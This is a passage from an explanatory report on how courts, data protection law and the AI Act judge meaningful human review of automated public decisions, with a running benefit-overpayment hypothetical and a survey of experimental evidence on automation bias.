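Sales suggested that a court reviewing a decision should expect the official to have considered whether the software's inputs have a justifiable link to the decision's purpose, how accurate the software is in live use, how important factors outside the algorithm are, and how uncertain it is that the inputs cause what the software predicts. Ms Cole could hardly consider any of this from two pages about Ms Reed unless the agency also told her how the software performs.

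Kazim and Tomlinson distinguish two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as Ms Cole does if she accepts the £1,000. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the software did not detect it. If the agency had been underpaying Ms Reed and the software never flagged it, perhaps nobody would look at her claim, and she might not know she had anything to challenge.

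A claimant often won't have to prove automation bias. If officials ignored Ms Reed's payslips, she can complain about that whatever the cause. A claim that depends on the bias is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a system that sorts cases by risk, in which every case marked high risk ends in a decision against the person. That pattern would be as ambiguous as a low override rate. The agency may not collect data that could resolve the ambiguity, or may not publish it in enough detail. Sales thought courts might also need expert evidence and cross-examination, both unusual in judicial review.

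Kazim and Tomlinson expect the person affected to be able to see the simpler failure, a missing consideration, but that depends on what the agency sends her. If Ms Reed's letter lists the payroll entries, she can see that the same wage appears twice. If it gives only the total, she may suspect that £1,000 is too much, but she can't tell whether anyone opened her payslips.

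## What data protection and AI law count as meaningful human involvement

Ms Reed could also argue that no human decided her case. Data protection law gives people extra rights when software alone makes an important decision about them, so it needs a test for whether a human took a real part in the decision.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include letting the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for meaningful information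 about the software's logic.

Much of this protection disappears if a human was meaningfully involved. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note, criticises the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for limiting the right to information about the logic behind a decision to solely automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for this information in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, an agency that adds a person to the process no longer has to explain its software under this right, which gives it a reason to add someone who does very little.

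The test for meaningful human involvement differs from personal satisfaction, which concerns who has the legal authority to decide. The Australian assistant director who closed Martin Davis's visa request used real judgment, so a European regulator would probably have called that a human decision. It was still unlawful, because only the minister could make it. Conversely, if a statute authorises a program to decide, the decision may be lawful with no human involved, and the person affected still gets the safeguards for automated decisions.

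### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

The GDPR doesn't define meaningful involvement. The usual test comes from guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, which the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as meaningful involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

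In the guidelines' example of a process that passes, software makes a recommendation, and a human reviews it and takes account of other factors before making the final decision. Mr Shah's report gives Ms Cole other information, such as the history of the claim and the rule that applies, but none of it would help her tell whether £1,000 is the right sum. "All the relevant data" presumably includes the payslips. The guidelines leave open whether she must look at them or can consider them through Mr Shah's account.

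The Spanish agency turned the test into a longer checklist. The reviewer needs the power to alter the outcome and enough training to evaluate it, including knowledge of the particular system. They also need independence, which an organisation can undermine by limiting how many decisions staff may dispute or by penalising them for disputing one. An organisation may also discourage questions about a system because it has invested in it.

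Finally, the reviewer must be able to step in before the decision takes effect, and must have the right tools, information and enough time. The information includes the affected person's data, how the organisation collected it, and facts about the case that the software ignored. The AEPD calculates that someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read 21 pages a minute.

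With a two-page summary of each report, the reviewer would have 200 pages to read in an eight-hour day, or nearly five minutes a case. But they would then depend on whoever wrote the summaries for the facts that the software ignored, so the agency would meet the requirement for time at the expense of the requirement for information.

### When a score is itself the decision

The regulators' guidelines cover the person who reviews the software's output. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the output could be a decision before anyone reviewed it. The case is known as SCHUFA, after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

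A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

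The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. That was enough for the score to affect the applicant significantly. SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the prohibition applied whether or not an applicant objected.

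The court was worried about a gap in the law that would leave OQ with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The judgment depends heavily on the finding about how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was less clear that the score was a decision than that it was automated, and that the court relied on the German court's description to settle this. A lender that often departs from the scores could argue that its own staff decide.

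Ms Reed's agency also differs from SCHUFA and the banks because it both runs the software and makes the final decision. It can explain both, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. A court might therefore hesitate to call the flag a decision and instead ask whether the agency's whole process meaningfully involved a human. But Ms Reed would argue that if the flag determines the outcome, it affects her just as much when the same organisation produces it.

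### Whether a preparer breaks the link

If Mr Shah copies the software's £1,000 figure into his report and Ms Cole approves it, she draws strongly on the software, perhaps without knowing it. His name on the report doesn't weaken the link between the flag and the decision. If he instead compares the payroll entries with the payslips, the decision rests on his comparison, and the flag only prompted it.

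A low override rate can't show whether reviewers deferred to the system or checked its output carefully and agreed. The banks in SCHUFA followed low scores in almost all cases, but a court that inferred reliance from agreement rates alone could mistake a careful agency for a careless one.

The Spanish agency gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole or a more open regime. Someone prepares a report that includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending, and a judge makes the decision. A prison officer who carries out the decision can't change it or the prediction, so the officer's involvement doesn't count as meaningful.

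The example leaves open whether the judge's involvement counts as meaningful. The judge has the authority that the officer lacks, but may know little about how the algorithm made its prediction. Even if the person who writes the report can't alter the prediction either, they could give the judge reasons to depart from it by describing the prisoner's behaviour over the past year and the job waiting after release. If the report contained only the prediction and the prisoner's criminal record, the judge would have little to weigh against the prediction.

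Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), identified five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. One is which stage counts as the decision, which the SCHUFA ruling later settled for credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. Another is that software can rule out some outcomes before a human sees the case. The US detention software did this when it could no longer recommend release, yet the officers who reviewed its recommendations might have passed any test limited to the last step. Binns and Veale warn that focusing on the final step can distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

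A process may also involve humans adequately in general but automate decisions about some groups of people. Binns and Veale add that it is unclear whether a decision's significance depends on its possible effects on someone or only on its actual effects in their case. For example, a flag that a caseworker clears the same afternoon might cost Ms Reed nothing, while the same kind of flag costs someone else £1,000. They expected courts and regulators to struggle to interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic cases.

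### Uber's risk team

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber staff who reviewed software flags were meaningfully involved in the decisions that followed. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software first detected possible fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and that its protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's information.

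The Amsterdam District Court had accepted a similar explanation at first instance and found meaningful human intervention on that basis. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* records that a deactivation required two employees to decide unanimously, after investigating using internal protocols and their own experience.

The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had done. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. It treated those decisions as solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the work of its Kraków risk team was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes this as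 the court rejecting Uber's attempt to rely on a human in the loop.

The fourth driver lost because the court thought his interview with Uber made real human intervention plausible enough. Neither side disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. An interview can give staff information that the software doesn't have, but they may not use it. If Mr Shah telephoned Ms Reed, she could tell him about the duplicate wage, but he could still copy £1,000 into his report.

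Uber failed to prove that its staff had thought about the three drivers, though the ruling does not establish that they hadn't. An agency that relies on its written procedures would face the same difficulty, because the procedures are evidence of what staff should do rather than what they did. Adding a second employee did not help Uber, since the court had no better evidence of what either employee had contributed.

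An Austrian court has also considered the controls an organisation puts around a decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, lists the controls that counted against finding the processing solely automated, including training advisers to make independent assessments, keeping records, and discussing results with the people concerned.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection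 authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. It will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Because the authority found that no human took part in these decisions, the fine gives little guidance on how much a human reviewer must do.

### The new British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced Article 22A, which came into force on 5 February 2026 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone.

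The Act also now lets British organisations make most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Shoosmiths argues that the old prohibition gave organisations an incentive to put a person in the process, and that this incentive no longer exists for many public-sector decisions.

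A smaller incentive remains, because an organisation with meaningful human involvement does not have to provide the new safeguards. This could leave Ms Reed worse off. If software alone demanded the £1,000, she could explain the duplicate wage and ask for a person to look at it. If Ms Cole's approval counted as meaningful, Ms Reed would not have those rights and would depend on the ordinary appeal process. A person who reviews the case after hearing from her may be more useful than one who approved the demand before she knew about it.

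Ministers can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, stating that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could in principle declare that reading a summary is enough. The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision does not count as entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The process would apparently pass this test even if the official never used that opportunity.

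The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explained how it understands the new test in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
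- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the human was involved. Designing the software or merely entering the data does not count as involvement.

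The last item on the list is narrower than the European wording in one respect. The software based its £1,000 finding on payroll records and Ms Reed's declared earnings, not her payslips, so Ms Cole could consider everything on which the finding was based and still miss the duplicate. The list is not exhaustive, and a regulator could insist that payslips in the file are relevant. But in one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, and the example doesn't mention any evidence from outside the system.

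Ms Reed might first have to show that the software made a decision at all. The ICO doesn't treat software as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The agency could argue that its software just compares two figures and takes 50p from every £1. She could reply that the software also had to work out which payroll entries were new earnings, and that it got this wrong. It would be easier to show that the £1,000 was significant, because the ICO gives refusing a benefit and issuing a penalty as examples of decisions with legal effects.

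The guidance was still a draft in June 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) invites comments on it and says the final version will inform a statutory code of practice. The wording could change, and courts might not adopt it.

### Managers who only glance at low scores

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment software that scores job applicants for suitability. Most employers told the ICO that the software supported their managers' decisions, and that managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand. The ICO thought many of the decisions were solely automated in practice.

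In one ICO case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made them. In a contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every score and answer and considers CVs before deciding, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement.

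This is the selective automation that Binns and Veale described. The manager has the same authority over every candidate but exercises it only for those with good scores. A benefit agency could do something similar by having managers open the file for large overpayments and approve small ones from the report alone. Its overall record of careful reviews would then be weak evidence of how anyone had handled Ms Reed's £1,000 case.

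Organisations may also misjudge their own processes. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study had also believed their managers were meaningfully involved, so the 1% may leave out many businesses whose staff only rubber-stamp automated decisions.

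### California's definition and the EU's AI Act

California's privacy regulations, which cover businesses but not government agencies, define human involvement more precisely. The human must know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision. They must also analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the software counts as having substantially replaced human decision-making. Businesses that already use such software for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the resulting duties.

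This definition is stricter than the ICO's draft in one way, because it includes other relevant information. Payslips that show a duplicate wage are clearly relevant to changing the £1,000, whether or not the software used them. The definition also calls for the same person to do the analysis and hold the authority, which is hard to satisfy in an office where one person examines the file and another signs.

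Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for humans to decide on. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, though simple payroll matching might not count as AI.

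Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it separately. Because the checks must be separate, a second person who approved the first one's report without examining the match wouldn't satisfy the rule. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate.

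These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### A signer who sees only the report

Suppose Ms Cole has full authority to change the £1,000 and understands how the payroll software works and where it goes wrong. She reads Mr Shah's two pages carefully but nothing else. If he copied the software's figure, she passes the first two parts of the European regulators' test but probably fails the third, because neither she nor Mr Shah considered the payslips. Ms Reed could also argue under SCHUFA that the agency drew strongly on the software, since neither of them changed its figure.

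If Mr Shah checked the payslips and corrected the sum to £400, it would be odd to call the decision solely automated. But the European guidelines can support two readings of Ms Cole's part in it. They describe a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement "in the decision process", which allows a regulator to count Mr Shah's work. They also describe the reviewer as one person who has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Neither of them fits this description, because Mr Shah lacked the authority and Ms Cole considered only his account. The first reading seems better, because Article 22 is meant to protect people from decisions by software, and a human corrected the software here.

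The Spanish agency would also examine whether Ms Cole could have obtained the payslips and had time to read them. Its criteria refer to what the reviewer must be able to know, so access to the file would help show that her review was meaningful even if she didn't open it. But the reviewer must also be diligent, and if the report gave her reason to open the file, not doing so would be hard to defend.

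After the Uber ruling, a Dutch court would want to know what either of them had contributed. A report that listed the payslips and explained the reduction to £400 would be good evidence of a contribution. If the sum stayed at £1,000, Ms Cole's training and authority would be poor evidence of one, because Uber's employees also had the power to decide.

Under the ICO's draft, whether Ms Cole's involvement counts as meaningful could depend on what the report contains. If it set out the payroll entries and declared earnings, she could take into account the data behind the finding, and might even notice the duplicate, but she could not do so if it gave only the total. California's definition, if it applied to her, would be harder to meet because she has not analysed the payslips herself, even when Mr Shah has. A business could argue that Mr Shah's account of the payslips is the relevant information,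 but a court would have to accept that analysing a summary is enough.

If the payroll software counted as high-risk AI, Article 14 of the AI Act would require its maker to give Ms Cole a way to understand and override its output. The maker could do this even if the agency's own workflow sent her only Mr Shah's two pages. Article 14 wouldn't determine whether she or the software had made the decision.

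## Automation bias and the evidence for it

Every test of meaningful involvement assumes that someone with the authority, training and information to correct a finding will do so when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated finding despite available evidence against it, is the best-known reason to doubt this. It can lead someone to act on a wrong finding (a commission error) or miss a problem the software did not flag (an omission error).

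The definition depends on what evidence is "available". If Ms Cole has only Mr Shah's two pages and can't open the file, she can approve the wrong sum without being biased. If she could have opened the file and didn't, the answer is less clear. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research, addresses this in *Automation*, a report for NASA. She counts it as a commission error to follow an automated instruction "at the expense of verifying it" against other available information. By that standard, leaving the file closed can be an error too. But a manager can't open every file, so it seems fair to call this a bias only when checking would have been a sensible use of her time.

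### Reliance that isn't automation bias

Someone who follows accurate software will sometimes make a mistake because of it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical program that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, used by doctors who get 80% right on their own. A doctor who always accepted its diagnosis would be right more often than one who always ignored it, but would repeat every error it made. Those errors alone would not show automation bias, because the doctor had followed a sensible policy. To show bias, a researcher has to show that the doctor had evidence that should have changed the diagnosis.

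People can also rely on software too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they should have. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but patient information that the AI lacked did.

Three other tendencies can look like automation bias. One is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure one sees. If Ms Cole read the payslips and cut the £1,000 only to £800, she might have been anchoring, and she might have done the same if a colleague had worked out the £1,000 by hand. Another is selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Ms Cole would show it if she accepted the flag on Ms Reed but would have questioned the same flag on a claimant with a different surname. The third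 is deference to people one takes to be experts. If Ms Cole was deferring in this way, she would have accepted the figure just as readily if it had come from Mr Shah.

A researcher can test whether automation adds anything to these tendencies by giving some people advice from software and others the same advice from a person. The early experiments instead compared people who had a computer's help with people who had none.

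### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier had studied automation bias for several years before they and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Skitka's NASA report describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

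Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

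The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or map, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

But the students also performed better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. An organisation that looked only at the total might reasonably keep the aid. The students who had it did better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, so an average can hide the cases where a human check matters most.

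The students were taking part for course credit and had seconds to respond, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often a benefits manager would make the same mistakes. But professional pilots made a similar error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Ms Cole might also believe, and tell an inspector, that she never approves a figure without checking it.

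### Four proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that following the software saves effort. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and argued in her paper that most will take "the road of least cognitive effort". The experiment only partly supports this. Students with the aid reported trying as hard as those without it and finding the tasks just as difficult. They were also no better at following the target with the joystick, so if the aid saved them effort, they did not noticeably put it into that task.

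Divided attention may explain some errors better, especially omissions. A student busy with the joystick could rely on the aid's announcements and look at the gauges only when prompted, without believing that the aid never failed. Alberdi (2009) warns that "over-reliance" lumps together several mechanisms, and that training, a favourite remedy, doesn't address all of them.

Another of Skitka's experiments, which also compared one- and two-person crews, supports that warning. Students whose training explained both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed. Telling people to distrust wrong instructions may help only when they receive an instruction, which they don't when the system misses an event.

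People may also stop checking because the software has usually been right, but on average the students underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors, which suggests that noticing its failures made them more careful, or that careful students noticed more failures.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as software becomes more reliable, it becomes harder and more expensive to motivate people to check it. Suppose Ms Cole needs ten minutes to check a file. If 5% of findings are wrong, she will find an error about every 20 files, or every three hours and 20 minutes. If 0.5% are wrong, she will find one about every 200 files, or every 33 hours or so. An agency that wants her to keep checking has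 to pay for those hours and give her some reason to stay alert.

Fear of blame may be another cause. Ms Cole can point to the software and Mr Shah if she approves a wrong figure, but she alone is responsible if she changes a correct one. Nevada's plan to investigate whenever a referee disagreed with its model would have increased this fear.

The experimental evidence on blame is indirect. In Skitka's study, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made professional pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but conscientious pilots might check more and err less anyway. These results concern responsibility for getting the task right, whereas Ms Cole might fear being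 blamed for disagreeing.

### The same advice from an algorithm or an expert

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, made the comparison that the flight simulator experiment lacked. They asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a secondary school's board and choosing which one of three new teachers would not have their contract renewed. For each teacher, respondents saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score out of ten that predicted the teacher's future performance.

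The researchers told some respondents, chosen at random, that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The scores always conflicted with the evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed evaluation, while another teacher had a bad one. The researchers counted respondents as following the score if they dropped the teacher with the 4.

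They ran the experiment three times, on members of the public in February and March 2020 and on civil servants in February 2021.

| Respondents | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most respondents dropped the teacher with the bad written evaluation, whether the scores came from an algorithm or from experts. Among the public, the differences between how respondents treated the two sources were small and could easily be due to chance. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the experts, a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction from automation bias.

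The civil servants answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned, in January 2021, over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to flag applications for closer scrutiny, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the respondents mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that was not significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the civil servants' caution mainly to the scandal, so this caution may fade.

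The study measured something different from the flight simulator experiments, so it does not refute their results. Skitka and her colleagues found that people with an automated aid missed things that people without one noticed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people who could see a conflict between two sources gave an algorithm no more weight than they gave an expert. Their respondents saw both sources side by side in a small table and had never used the scoring tool before. The researchers suggest that officials may defer more after working with a reliable system for a while.

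The study also can't show that overriding the score was right, because the teachers were imaginary and nobody could say which one would have performed worst. A score that really was 95% accurate might deserve more weight than a paragraph from human resources, in which case the respondents who ignored it relied on it too little.

The comparison suggests that putting a person's name on a figure wouldn't make someone in Ms Cole's position less likely to defer to it. If Mr Shah copies the software's £1,000 into his report, she might treat it as his own work. The civil servants were less willing to follow a score when they knew it came from an algorithm, and she wouldn't have that reason for caution if the report didn't mention the software.

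The written evaluations may be even more relevant to Ms Cole. They were short summaries by another official. About eight in ten members of the public, and a larger share of the civil servants, followed them rather than a conflicting score that the researchers had described as highly accurate. The respondents could not check the evaluations against the teachers' records. The experiment does not show why they preferred the evaluations, but Mr Shah's report is also a colleague's written account, and Ms Cole may find it persuasive for the same reasons.

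### Teachers with Moroccan surnames

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. In March 2020 they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname in some versions and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, in others. Among 792 respondents of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% against the one with the Dutch surname. The effect was no stronger when the score came from an algorithm.

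This evidence is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the score against 5.0% of the teachers with the Moroccan surname and 8.3% of those with the Dutch one. The researchers think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also accept that officials surveyed through a panel with links to the government may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

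Selective adherence matters for oversight because a signer who adheres selectively might still have a respectable override rate. Suppose Ms Cole questions flags on claimants with Dutch surnames but approves the same flags on claimants with Moroccan surnames. She would be using her own judgment, but her corrections would help only some of the people who needed them.

### Greek teachers and a mark that was too harsh

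In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a marking task with a right answer. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved 8, or one and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers, at random, that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

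When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were off by an average of about 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI system. The difference of 0.2 points is about 14% of the average error among teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the mark. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

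The label has a modest effect. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still fell well short of the right mark, although they could have worked it out by counting the correct answers. Goulas and colleagues see signs of strong anchoring on the proposed mark. But no group graded the exercise without a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from anchoring.

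The researchers suggest that teachers accepted the AI system's harsh mark because they took strictness as a sign of competence. This is plausible but not established. Teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI system's in both scenarios, though by less when the mark was harsh, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own marks. It is also uncertain whether younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were more prone to the effect, because the estimates for some of these groups overlapped with those for other teachers.

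A harsh mark resembles Ms Reed's £1,000 because both errors hurt the person the decision is about. If officials are also more likely to leave a harsh finding unchanged when it comes from software, human review would be least useful to the people who need it most. A single survey exercise is weak evidence for this, especially since an official who accepts an overpayment finding also protects public money, while a teacher who accepts a low mark does not.

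### When the advice comes with reasons

Mr Shah's report gives Ms Cole reasons for recovering the money, not just a number. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier experiment from Harvard Business School, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasons help a reviewer catch errors. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, and had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. The screeners worked alone on some entries. On others they saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, either by itself or with a written rationale.

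Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had the AI's help. On criteria that called for judgment, they followed a recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference to how they treated recommendations on factual criteria. Experts were just as susceptible as other screeners.

Greater agreement would be good if the rationales helped screeners recognise sound advice. Lane and colleagues addressed this in a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which analysed 3,002 screening decisions. They found that screeners given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than those working alone, but that adding rationales did not improve the quality of decisions. They also found evidence that rationales may lead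 people to reject unconventional entries with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that rationales can suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation.

Lane and colleagues explain that the same process of predicting text produces both the recommendation and the rationale, so the rationale can be coherent even when the recommendation is wrong. If Mr Shah copies the software's figure and then writes a paragraph to justify it, his paragraph can also be coherent even when the figure is wrong.

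Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas led an experiment that found a similar result on a different task. An AI system predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. ScienceBlog quotes her conclusion that explanations did not lead people to make better or fairer decisions.

When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen a rationale. Reading more closely may have made them sceptical, or they may already have been sceptical and gone looking for evidence. Either way, they could examine the entry itself, whereas Ms Cole may have only the report.

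### Judges, tax officials and doctors

Evidence from real decisions is thinner and harder to interpret, because officials know things about a case that researchers don't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of courts in Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring a risk assessment before trial. Judges released more defendants immediately afterwards, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. If the judges had deferred to the scores, the change should have lasted. They were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant, which looks more like selective adherence than deference. Stevenson compared records from before and after the reform, so other changes may explain part of the pattern.

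In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax employees also manually checked each application the algorithm flagged and could ask the family for more information. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. This is strong evidence that manual checks can fail on a large scale, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because the officials may have shared the prejudice built into the algorithm and could have reached some of the same results on their own.

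Professional training may help less than hoped when evidence against the software builds up slowly. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which an AI system classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The classification was wrong, and the doctors could have discovered this from the results of treating successive patients. In one version the treatment had no effect on anyone, but the doctors failed to notice and seemed to do no better than people without medical training. A signer has even less chance of learning from results, because the agency may never tell her which of her approvals were wrong.

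Psychology may not be the main reason staff in a benefit office accept automated flags. *How context matters* (2025), in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, examines whether front-line welfare staff can oversee automated systems, and notes that earlier research focused on cognitive limitations. A caseworker with a long queue and no access to the payroll records might accept nearly every flag, which would look like automation bias from the outside. Time and access to the records might help this caseworker, but a warning about bias would do little.

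### From front-line reviewers to signers

People seem most likely to follow software into an error when checking takes attention they need for something else, and less likely when the contrary evidence is right beside the advice. The flight simulator and the Dutch survey fit this pattern, but they differ in too many ways to attribute the results to any one difference. Most respondents in the Dutch survey rejected the score when they could see a reason to. A signer who relies on a report may not see such a reason, because the person who wrote the report may have left it out.

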